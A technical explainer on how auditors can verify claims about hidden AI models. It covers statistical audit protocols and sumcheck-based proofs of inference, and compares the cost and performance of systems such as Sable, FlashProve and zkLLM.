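The protocol works if *g* is greater than 2κ. A true claim can look up to κ worse to the auditor's judges than it is, and a false claim up to κ better, so the gap shrinks from *g* to η = *g* − 2κ. With a five-point gap, the judges must disagree in fewer than 2.5% of cases. If they disagree in 10%, the gap must be more than 20 points, so an insurer that claims a 5% rate of harmful outputs might pass with a true rate of 25%.

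Since a single mismatch no longer proves that the platform lied, the auditor repeats the binary-splitting check many times and counts the mismatches. An honest platform's mismatch rate is at most about κ, while a platform that reports a false total can't keep its rate much below *g* − κ. The auditor rejects if more than a fraction *g*/2 of the checks produce mismatches. With graded scores, the auditor draws a random threshold for each check and records a mismatch if the two scores fall on opposite sides of it, so scores of 0.7 and 0.6 count as a mismatch 10% of the time.

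The auditor's evaluations grow in proportion to g/η² and the platform's in proportion to 1/η². If κ stays below a fixed fraction of g that is less than one half, these rates are again 1/g and 1/g². The constants in the proof are large, however. With a five-point gap, 1% disagreement and a 1% chance of error, the formulas require about 252,000 evaluations from the platform and 9,450 from the auditor. An unaided auditor allowing for the same disagreement would need about 11,800, so the proof would save the auditor only about a fifth of its evaluations. The saving is larger for narrower gaps, and a tighter analysis might lower the constants. For graded scores, a variant that ignores differences up to γ can cut the auditor's evaluations by a factor of about twenty when the two sides' judges give scores that are always close but rarely identical.

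The protocol does not check how often the platform's judges disagree with the auditor's, so someone has to establish that separately. Both sides also have to choose their judges before the audit. The certified average is the one the platform's judges would give. If they are more lenient than the auditor's, the certificate reflects their leniency, up to the agreed mismatch.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) addresses a similar problem for computations that rely on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. Its proofs still work when a small fraction of those answers are wrong, but they verify the result of a computation, whereas an audit needs a statistic about a model.

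### Is the model good for its type?

An error rate of 15% may be the best that a given type of model can achieve, or it may be poor. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied how a platform could prove that its model is close to the best of its type. They call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of learning from random examples. The model *h* passes if

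error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any model in the class) + ε

A client might, for example, pay a company to train a model. A proof that the company ran the agreed training program would not show that the model is good, since the data might be poor or the training might have got stuck on a bad solution.

The auditor can estimate the left side from random cases. The right side is harder because it concerns every model in the class, but the platform can help. In the simplest class, each rule approves every request for payment below a single cut-off and denies the rest. The insurer points out that 8% of all cases are requests under $1,000 that it should deny, and another 8% are requests over $5,000 that it should approve. A cut-off of $1,000 or more wrongly approves all of the small ones, and a lower cut-off wrongly denies all of the large ones. Every rule in the class therefore has an error rate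 of at least 8%, and the auditor can confirm this by estimating the two shares.

For a class of rules with many cut-offs, certificates of this kind reduce the auditor's sample to roughly the square root of what it would need to estimate the lowest error on its own. For another class, the platform has to choose which cases to get correct answers for, while the auditor needs correct answers only for random cases. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verifying a model takes almost as many samples as learning one. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later proved a lower bound on the auditor's samples that grows with the square root of the VC dimension, a measure of a class's flexibility. Verifying a plain error rate takes the same number of samples however flexible the model is, so it is a much more practical target for large neural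 networks. But a certificate that a model has a 15% error rate doesn't show whether a competent developer would have reached 5%.

### Properties of the population itself

Some claims concern only the data, such as how many different items a population contains or whether they are all equally common. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) shows that a platform can substantially reduce the number of samples an auditor needs to check such claims only by drawing many more samples itself. For example, an unaided auditor needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples to check that a population is spread evenly over some unknown subset of *N* possible items. To lower that order of growth, the honest platform has to draw on the order of *N* samples. For a million possible items, ignoring constants, the auditor needs 10,000 samples alone. Earlier protocols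 by Herman and Rothblum reduce this to about 1,000, but require the platform to draw about a million.

In their proof, the auditor fabricates the platform's message. If the platform has seen only a small part of the population, the auditor can imitate its message by mixing invented items into the auditor's own sample. Since the auditor could have produced such a message alone, receiving it from the platform doesn't reduce the number of samples the auditor needs. The result holds for every form of interaction, including protocols whose soundness depends on cryptography. Commenting on Herman and Rothblum's paper, Goldreich mentions unpublished work with Rothblum that gives proofs needing fewer samples, though only for unnatural properties.

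These limits are why Couteau and colleagues separate drawing cases from evaluating them. In their protocols for real data, the platform reduces the number of cases the auditor has to evaluate, but not the number it has to draw.

### Checking whether a model contradicts itself

In 2026, Orr Paradise, Oliver Richardson, Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser studied whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, a question that requires no sample. Suppose the insurer's model implies that 80% of fraudulent requests and 20% of honest ones arrive late, but also that 50% of late requests and 20% of punctual ones are fraudulent. Each figure is plausible on its own. But the odds of lateness are 16 times as high for fraudulent requests as for honest ones under the first two figures, while the odds of fraud are only 4 times as high for late requests as for punctual ones under the other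 two. No population could produce all four figures, because these two ratios are equal in any population.

Once someone points out a contradiction like this, an auditor can confirm it with a short calculation. Finding one is much harder when the model covers a vast number of possible events. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) proves that deciding whether two sets of conditional probabilities are compatible is co-NP-complete if none of the probabilities is zero. An efficient general method would therefore imply P = NP. If zeros can occur, the problem is at least as hard, because a contradiction can then involve a long chain of probabilities and be missed by checking them four at a time.

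Paradise and colleagues leave the hard computation to the platform. According to Couteau and colleagues, the platform supplies a long proof that the auditor reads in only a few places, and the two also exchange messages. The auditor can then check in polynomial time that the model's probabilities are approximately consistent with some population. This method needs a full description of the model, whereas auditing an average requires only the ability to query it. The method also accepts a model that is consistently wrong, since the population that fits the model's probabilities need not resemble the real one.

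## How can a platform prove what a hidden model computed?

Spot checks catch false outputs only if the auditor controls a copy of the model or the insurer proves each output. If the model is hidden, the auditor can't have a copy, so the insurer has to supply a proof of inference, which certifies that a committed model produced a given output from a given input.

Neural networks suit this kind of proof because most of their computation is multiplying by matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing one. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and then applies a simple non-linear function to the results.

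### Checking a product without recomputing it

Suppose the insurer claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s how to test this with a random list of numbers *r*. The auditor multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and checks whether this equals *C* times *r*. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, uses this check to introduce how randomness can help.

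This example uses arithmetic modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the insurer reports 51 instead of 50. The auditor picks *r* = (2, 5). *B* times *r* is (40, 54), and *A* times (40, 54) is (148, 336), which leaves remainders of (47, 33). The reported *C* times *r* is (148, 341), which leaves (47, 38). The second remainders differ, so the auditor rejects the reported product.

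The false entry is too large by 1, so the mismatch equals the second number in *r*. The check misses the error only if that number is 0, which has a probability of 1/101. Any other false product also passes the check with a probability of at most 1/101, and a larger modulus can make this probability arbitrarily small.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models and tests it on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion public weights. When the model processes 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), one step in each of its 64 layers multiplies a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix. Computing this product directly takes about 580 billion multiplications of single numbers. Freivalds' check takes about 276 million, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

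However, this check requires the auditor to read all three matrices, including the one that contains the secret weights. Keeping the model hidden requires a method in which the auditor needs only one value derived from each matrix.

### The sumcheck protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol, which lets an auditor check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up.

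A small example uses the polynomial

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

The insurer claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y each range over 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The exchange goes as follows, again modulo 101.

1. The insurer adds up over y only and leaves x as a variable X. It sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 3.
2. The auditor checks that the values of this expression at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random challenge, 4, and computes 5 · 4 + 3 = 23. The insurer now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
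3. The insurer sets x to 4, leaves y as a variable Y, and sends g(4, Y) = 8 + 7Y.
4. The auditor checks that 8 + 15 = 23, picks the challenge 5, and computes 8 + 7 · 5 = 43.
5. The auditor evaluates g(4, 5) itself: 8 + 15 + 20 = 43. The values match, and it accepts.

If the insurer claims 12 instead, it can't send 5X + 3, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 11. It has to send some other line, such as 6X + 3, and then defend a false value in the next round:

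| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 11 | 12 |
| Message 1 | 5X + 3 | 6X + 3 |
| Value at challenge 4 | 23 | 27 |
| Message 2 | 8 + 7Y | 8 + 11Y |
| Value at challenge 5 | 43 | 63 |
| Auditor's own value of g(4, 5) | 43 | 43 |

Two different lines meet in at most one point. The insurer can choose where its false line meets the true one, but it must choose before it sees the challenge. Its chance of escaping detection is at most 1/101 in each round and at most 2/101, or about 2%, over both rounds.

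In general, a false claim about a polynomial with *n* variables, each appearing to a power of at most *d*, escapes with a probability of at most

n · d / |F|

where |F| is the size of the field, the set of numbers in which the arithmetic takes place. The example uses a field of 101 numbers. Sable's sumchecks draw their challenges from a field of about 2^124, which makes the bound for thirty variables and squared terms less than one in 10^35. Thirty variables are enough for a sum of a billion terms, and the exchange takes only thirty rounds. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, the auditor's task shrinks from summing over all the inputs to evaluating the polynomial at a single random one.

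### From one sum to a whole network

To apply sumcheck to a network, the platform first treats its matrices as polynomials. It numbers the positions in a list in binary and uses the binary digits as variables. The polynomial in the example represents the list 0, 2, 3, 6 because it is the only polynomial without squares or higher powers that takes these values at the four combinations of 0 and 1. It also has values at points outside the list, such as 43 at (4, 5). If two lists differ in even one entry, their polynomials differ at nearly every point of a large field, so comparing them at one random point will almost certainly reveal the difference.

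Each entry of the matrix product *C* is the sum of the numbers in a row of *A* multiplied by the matching numbers in a column of *B*. The same formula holds for the matrices' polynomials, so the value of *C*'s polynomial at a random point is a sum of products of values of *A*'s and *B*'s polynomials. The platform and the auditor can run a sumcheck on this sum, which takes 13 rounds for rows of 5,120 numbers. The auditor is left with two claims, one about the value of *A*'s polynomial at a random point and one about *B*'s.

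In a network, *A* holds the numbers that enter a layer and *B* holds its weights. *A* is the output of the previous layer, so the two sides can check the claim about it with another sumcheck and work backwards until they reach the input, which the auditor knows. If the claim about the network's output is false, the claim at each earlier step is also false, except with a tiny probability, and the last one contradicts either the known input or the weights. This chain of sumchecks is called GKR, after Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, who introduced it in 2008. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, name it as one of the main building blocks of proofs for neural networks. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) lists it among the steps that led from interactive proofs to today's short zero-knowledge proofs.

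Sable's prover first runs the model forwards and commits to the intermediate results that the proof will need. It then goes through the layers backwards and runs the sumchecks.

### Lookup tables for the non-linear steps

Sumcheck works on additions and multiplications. Rounding and the functions between the matrix products, such as exponentials, are hard to express in those terms. For these, the platform can instead use a public table that lists every permitted input with its correct output, and prove that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

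Sable uses a method called LogUp. The platform commits to all the values it looked up, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and to a count *m*(*v*) of how often it used each table entry *v*. The auditor then picks a random number *Z*, and the platform proves that

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

where the left side runs over the lookups and the right side over the table. If the platform looked up 2 once and 3 twice, both sides are 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3). If it also used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side has an extra term 1/(Z − 5). No choice of counts can reproduce that term, so the two sides differ for nearly every *Z*. For pairs of an input and an output, the auditor supplies a second random number β, and the platform combines each pair into the single value input + β · output.

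The platform can also use tables to prove that a result was rounded correctly. Suppose the model divides 50 by 4 and rounds the result, with halves going up, so the correct answer is 13. To prove that a number *c* is the right answer, the platform shows that 50 + 2 − 4*c* appears in a table containing 0, 1, 2 and 3. The expression is 0 for 13, 4 for 12 and −4 for 14, so only 13 passes.

Sable's prover combines all its fixed tables into one with 2^26 (about 67 million) rows. It also uses lookups to prove that the next token was chosen correctly. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the platform proves that no other token in the vocabulary of about 152,000 scores higher. If the model picks at random, the random numbers come from a seed that depends on a value supplied by the customer, so the platform can't choose them.

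### Why the model must use whole numbers

Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,010. Solberg points out that the order can change with the software and with how many requests the server handles together. A difference in the last digit can change which token the model picks, and then every later token may differ. The statement "this model produced this reply" is therefore too imprecise to prove.

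Sable solves this with an integer model, in which every step is exact whole-number arithmetic and every rounding follows a fixed rule. Its weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, scaled by powers of two. All the provers that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to integers or to numbers with a fixed number of decimal places.

The conversion changes the model. On a standard text collection, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, while two common 8-bit compressed versions matched the original at about 94% and 95.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the integer version scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%. A certificate applies only to the integer model, so an insurer that uses the original to serve its customers has proved nothing about their decisions. Solberg proposes serving the integer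 model itself, and Sable includes software that does so.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that providers don't run the integer version. A floating-point model's replies sometimes differ from the integer version's, so even an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof. These failures can also leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden intermediate values. Song's alternative leaves the floating-point model unchanged, checks randomly chosen blocks of its computation, and accepts any result within a calculated rounding tolerance. This guarantee is much weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings require more samples.

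Floating-point arithmetic can also be proved exactly. In *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a system that supports standard double-precision arithmetic. They tested it on datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so their results don't show that it would work for a large language model.

### Why every quantity must stay below the size of the field

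The equations in a proof hold modulo a prime, but the model's arithmetic uses ordinary whole numbers. The two agree only if no value is large enough to wrap around the prime.

In the rounding example, the platform had to show that 50 + 2 − 4*c* is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Modulo 101, the number 38 also passes, because 52 − 4 × 38 is −100, which equals 1 modulo 101. A dishonest platform could then prove that 50 divided by 4 is 38. A second lookup prevents this by showing that *c* is at most 25. The expression then lies between −48 and 52, a range too small to wrap around, so only 13 satisfies both conditions.

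Sable's prime is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.13 billion. This makes the arithmetic fast because each number fits in a single machine word, but a model's intermediate results can come close to the prime. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2^29. Solberg therefore lists a bound for every equation and proves that none of them can wrap around the prime. Some sums are too long for this, so the integer model's definition splits them into blocks and rounds each block before adding them. Other systems, such as zkLLM, use primes of about 256 bits, which are large enough to hold any intermediate value, but each multiplication then takes several machine operations.

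Missing bounds are easy to overlook. One step in Sable multiplies a sum of squares by a power of two to bring it into the range from 16,384 to 65,535. If the sum is 130,050 and a dishonest platform multiplies it by 2^14, the result exceeds the prime modulus by 32,767. That remainder falls in the permitted range, so the platform could have used the wrong scale without being detected. An extra lookup now limits the size of the sum. Solberg tested a forged proof of this kind, and Sable's verifier rejected it with the lookup and accepted it without.

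The number of lookups also has to stay below the prime. Modulo 101, 101 copies of 1/(Z − 5) add up to 0, so a platform that used a forbidden value exactly 101 times would pass the LogUp test. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime, so the prover divides them into batches of at most 2^30 and keeps a separate count for each.

These limits also reduce the model's accuracy. Solberg traced about a third of the accuracy that the integer version loses in predicting text to two sets of 8-bit numbers used in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. If those numbers had 12 bits, the scores computed from them would no longer fit the table of exponentials, and rounding the scores to fit would add work to the proof.

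If an input pushes a value out of range, an integer model with such limits also has no defined output, and an honest platform has to refuse to answer. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, although someone who knew the weights might be able to construct one.

### Polynomial commitments in place of the weights

At the end of each layer's sumcheck, the auditor has to check a claim about the value of the weights' polynomial at a random point. In the small example, the auditor knew the formula and could compute g(4, 5) itself, but it can't do that when the weights are hidden.

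A polynomial commitment solves this problem. It is a fingerprint of a list of numbers encoded as a polynomial, and it lets the platform prove the polynomial's value at any point the auditor chooses. The platform publishes the fingerprint once, before the audit, and every later proof refers to it.

Sable's version folds the list in half repeatedly. To find the value at (4, 5) for the list 0, 2, 3, 6, the platform takes neighbouring pairs and combines each with the first coordinate, 4:

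- (1 − 4) · 0 + 4 · 2 = 8
- (1 − 4) · 3 + 4 · 6 = 15

It then combines 8 and 15 with the second coordinate, 5, and gets (1 − 5) · 8 + 5 · 15 = 43, as before. Each fold halves the list, so a list of eight million numbers takes 23 folds.

The auditor has to check, without reading the committed list, that the platform folded it honestly. To make this possible, the platform encodes the list with a Reed–Solomon code, which doubles its length. Changing even one value in the original list changes more than half of the encoded values. The platform hashes the encoded values, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until only a short fingerprint remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the platform later reveal the value at any one position and prove that it matches the fingerprint.

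The platform also commits to each folded version. The auditor picks random positions and checks that the values there combine correctly from one version to the next. Sable's verifier checks 153 positions. In Solberg's analysis, a false value has about a 0.72 chance of passing each check, and so about a one in 10^22 chance of passing them all. That analysis combines known theorems in a way that no published theorem covers exactly.

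Xia and colleagues describe a second family of commitments, in which the fingerprint is a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. Either family works with the same sumchecks. Hash-based commitments have the advantage that they will probably remain secure against quantum computers.

A commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show that every weight lies between −127 and 127, as Sable's bounds assume. If the weights are public, anyone can check this and recompute the fingerprint. For a hidden model, the platform would have to prove that its weights are in this range once for each version, and Solberg has not built that proof.

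### What zero knowledge adds

Sable's proofs are still not zero-knowledge, because each message reveals something about the weights, even though the auditor never receives the full list. Every proof opens each encoded column of weights at 153 random places. The longest columns have 2^23 values, encoded as 2^24, and any half of the encoded values is enough to calculate the rest. Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight in the model. The current version of Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

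The sumcheck messages also leak information. In the example, 5X + 3 reveals that the terms with x = 0 add up to 3 and those with x = 1 to 8. The platform can hide this with a random polynomial, say h(x, y) = 7 + 20x + 9y, whose four values add up to 86. It commits to h and states the sum 86 before the exchange starts. The auditor then picks a random multiplier, say 3, and the two sides run the sumcheck on g + 3h. The claimed sum becomes 11 + 3 · 86 = 269, or 67 modulo 101, and the first message becomes 24X + 72. An auditor who doesn't know h can't recover 5X + 3 from this message. The masking doesn't help the platform cheat, because if the claimed sum of 11 were false, the combined claim could be true for at most one multiplier.

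To protect the weights, the platform adds random numbers to each list before encoding it, so the positions it opens reveal nothing about the real entries. It also mixes a random value into each hash at the bottom of the Merkle tree, which stops anyone from confirming a guess about the data. Solberg describes these techniques as standard but notes that combining them with Sable's prover would need its own security analysis.

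FlashProve, a system from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, already hides the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in the proof assistant Lean. These proofs do not cover the prover program. One commitment to the weights works for about 16 million requests, whereas Sable's works for any number of proofs because it hides nothing.

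### Replacing the auditor's challenges with a hash

So far, an auditor has supplied every challenge. Sable's verifier needs about 506,000 challenges for one reply involving 4,096 tokens, and each has to come after the message it tests. Exchanging that many messages with every customer would be impractical.

Non-interactive proofs avoid the exchange by using a hash function to generate the challenges, as Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. In the sumcheck example, the insurer would hash the commitment, the claimed sum of 11 and the message 5X + 3, and use the result modulo 101 as its first challenge. For the second challenge, it would hash all of this together with 8 + 7Y. Whoever checks the proof later recomputes both hashes and rejects the proof if either challenge doesn't match.

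A dishonest platform can still choose its messages, but each change produces a new challenge that it can't predict. The hash must cover everything that the challenge is supposed to test. In Sable, the hash input starts with the commitment to the model, the prompt and the reply. The platform then adds its commitments to the intermediate results, computes the random numbers for the lookups, and finally computes which positions to open in the Merkle trees. Designers have sometimes left out something the hash needed to cover, with serious consequences.

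With a hash, the insurer can also discard a failed attempt at cheating, alter its first message and try again in private, whereas an auditor would see the failure. In arithmetic modulo 101, a hundred or so tries would probably produce a false proof that passes. The chance of success per try must therefore be extremely small. Solberg's bound for Sable is about 2^−103 for each hash computed, so a platform that computed 2^64 hashes would have about one chance in 700 billion. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes, which the platform must solve in every attempt before it learns which positions to open. The bound also assumes that the hash function behaves like a truly random one.

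A person checking the resulting file needs the input and output, the model's commitment, and a fingerprint of the integer model's other constants. Solberg stresses that the last two must come from a public registry, not from the platform's reply, because a platform that supplied its own constants could choose its own lookup tables. Nobody chooses the challenges, so a dishonest auditor can't pick them to extract secrets. A customer whose claim the insurer denied could give the file to a court years later, and the court could verify the decision even if the insurer no longer existed.

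## What does a certificate cost to produce, and what does it cost to check?

In the fastest systems with published overheads in late 2026, producing a certificate for a large language model's reply takes the insurer roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time as computing the reply. A court can then check the certificate in about twenty seconds on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

### The systems of late 2026

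Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve. Like Sable, FlashProve uses an integer model, lookup tables, and commitments built from Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees. Solberg lists several differences. FlashProve works in a 64-bit field, and by default it checks only the next token the model would choose after a given text, whereas a Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the rule that ended it. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply under a looser rule, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to its speed.

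*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole reply at once. A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but the prover already has the finished text, so it can verify every token in a single pass. Sable does the same. DeepProve's published results are for two much smaller models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (270 million).

Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million of seed funding in August 2026, has published its own measurements for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which it labels alpha results. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable named neither its proof system nor the parameters behind its security claims. The company has not published its code either, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

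zkLLM, from 2024, shows where the field stood two years earlier. It combines sumchecks for the matrix products with lookup tables and a special protocol for attention.

| System and model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hardware for proving | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve: Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB per request | 17 s on 24 CPU threads, 21 s on one | One H100 GPU | Yes, but not the architecture |
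| Sable: Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens (44 per second) | 141 MB | 19 s on one CPU core | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | No |
| Attestable (vendor's own figures): Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 0.16 to 0.65 s on a CPU | One H100 GPU | Yes, according to the vendor |
| DeepProve: GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute (2.9 and 1.4 per second) | – | 1 to 3.7 s | CPU servers | Yes |
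| zkLLM (2024): a 13-billion-parameter model | 803 s for 2,048 tokens (2.6 per second) | Under 0.2 MB | – | One A100 GPU | Yes |

The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security, and those for zkLLM from Xia and colleagues.

These rows differ in model and hardware as well as proof system. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so computing a token uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters. Solberg finds that FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per token and active parameter. By a similar measure, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable, though Sable ran on a newer GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's technical paper. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

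That rate doesn't measure how long a customer would wait. A full batch of 24 requests contains 24,576 tokens, which take nearly four minutes at 110 tokens per second. More machines can shorten the wait in some designs. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's output to 1,855 tokens per minute by splitting the work between several machines.

### What the overhead figures compare

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same reply with Solberg's own software for the integer model. It takes about 90 times as long as SGLang, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version. FlashProve's overhead per GPU was about 72 times across all runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, measured against the serving program vLLM on eight H100s. That comparison counts only the time vLLM takes to process a prompt, which is shorter per token than the time it takes to write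 new tokens.

A prover looks more efficient when its overhead is measured against a slow baseline. Sable's overhead for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17 to 21 times, largely because Solberg's serving software generates tokens five times more slowly with that model than with the larger Qwen3-32B. noze found that another paper reported an overhead of about 1,000 times for proving a small network, although the paper's own timings, 0.008 and 0.6 seconds, give a ratio of 75.

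The ratios also leave out the throughput lost by serving an integer model. With 32 requests at a time, Solberg's software produced 213 tokens per second, counting the time spent reading prompts, while the 8-bit version in SGLang produced 366. An insurer that served the integer model to be able to prove any decision later would lose about 40% of its capacity, whether or not anyone asked for a proof. Better software could probably recover some of this, since the largest loss comes from reading prompts, which Solberg's program does two at a time.

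### Where the cost comes from

Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. GPUs run AI models quickly because they have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The numbers in a proof have 31 to about 256 bits, and Xia and colleagues note that provers run almost entirely on the GPU's ordinary integer circuits.

The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, most of which a model can discard once the next layer has used them. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens commits to about 117 billion numbers, of which 34 billion are weights and nearly all the rest are intermediate values, about 20 million per token. The number per token grows with the length of the text because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Sable takes 1.57 times as long to prove one text of 16,384 tokens as to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens, which have the same total length.

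Committing to all these numbers alone takes a long time. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove one of its values. The Sable proof contains more than 400 times as many numbers.

The values Sable's prover needs don't all fit in a GPU's memory together, so it works through the model one layer at a time and later recomputes the values it could not keep. An earlier version recomputed every layer three times at the end. Removing two of those passes accounts for most of the drop from 479 to 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. The prover still runs out of memory on a 96 GB GPU when proving one text of 32,000 tokens or eight texts of 4,096 tokens each. FlashProve needs only an 80 GB GPU, but it also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

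Which of these takes the most work depends on the system and the input. Xia and colleagues measured six provers, including one for fine-tuning, in which a small set of added weights changes while the large model stays fixed. As they lengthened the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the work of opening the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed, while the work on intermediate values grew. Work that depends on the model's size therefore makes up a larger share of the total when the input is short.

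This limits how much special hardware for any one step can help. When engineers accelerated sumcheck on a GPU, for example, the commitments became the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware accelerators for proofs and found that only three had results for a machine-learning model. All three results were for image-recognition networks, which are much simpler to prove than language models. The designers' reported speed-ups are therefore poor evidence of how much faster proving a chatbot's answer will become.

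### Costs per model and costs per answer

FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before it can prove anything. Spread over the 16 million requests that one commitment covers, this adds about a seventh of a millisecond per request. In a small audit, the commitment can take longer than the proving. At FlashProve's rate, proving 182 requests of 1,024 tokens takes about 28 minutes. The platform has to repeat the commitment whenever it changes the weights, so frequent updates increase the time needed to stay auditable.

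Sable's prover has another one-off cost, about 24 minutes to compile its software on each new type of machine.

Some designs try to do more of the work in advance. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the platform proves a statement about each weight matrix once and reuses that proof in later multiplications.

Batching spreads the work of handling the weights over several answers. Solberg calculates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at a public price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, but 4.4 cents if the prover handles four such requests together. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the weights account for more of the work, proving four requests takes 2.15 times as long as proving one. However, everyone who checks a Sable batch has to see all the prompts and answers in it, so the insurer couldn't put several customers' claims in one batch and give each customer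 the proof. An auditor who is entitled to see the whole audit set can accept batches without loss of privacy.

### What the checker needs

A certificate is easy to check mainly because the auditor needs little equipment. Sable's verifier runs on one CPU core and needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights. It takes 19 seconds to check a 4,096-token text, ten times as long as the GPU took to compute the reply. Quadrupling the length to 16,384 tokens roughly doubles the checking time, to 40 seconds.

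Proof size can be a bigger obstacle. Solberg considers Sable's proofs suitable for auditors but impractical to attach to every reply. zkLLM's proofs are more than 700 times smaller because it uses elliptic-curve commitments, but these commitments require slower 256-bit arithmetic.

A technique called recursion can shrink a large proof without changing how the platform made it. The platform checks the large proof itself, then produces a smaller proof that the check succeeded and sends the customer only the smaller one. Solberg estimates that the first round of recursion would add about 10% to the work of producing a Sable proof, but has so far built only the part that proves the hash computations. To prepare for recursion, Solberg redesigned the proof so that checking it takes about a quarter as many hash operations, which also reduced its size from 377 MB to 141 MB.

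### When a proof saves work

For a public model, anyone who doubts an answer can run the model again. A proof saves computation only if enough people would otherwise rerun it. The break-even point below is calculated from Solberg's measurements and is not one of Solberg's own results.

Let running the model once cost 1, producing the proof *c*, and checking it *v*. If *N* parties each run the model again, they spend *N* between them. With a proof, the total is *c* + *Nv*, which is lower if

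N > c / (1 − v)

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as much compute as running the model. When checking the proof takes almost no compute, the proof saves compute overall once more than about 41 to 50 parties would otherwise rerun the model to verify the same answer. If checking took a fifth as much compute as running the model, the upper figure would rise to about 63.

Anyone who already has the finished reply can also check it faster than the platform wrote it, because checking takes only one pass over the text. Solberg's software takes 1.3 seconds to read a prompt of nearly 4,096 tokens, while the 50-fold figure is based on 1.86 seconds for reading the prompt and writing 16 tokens. If each check takes 1.3 seconds, the break-even point is about 71 parties.

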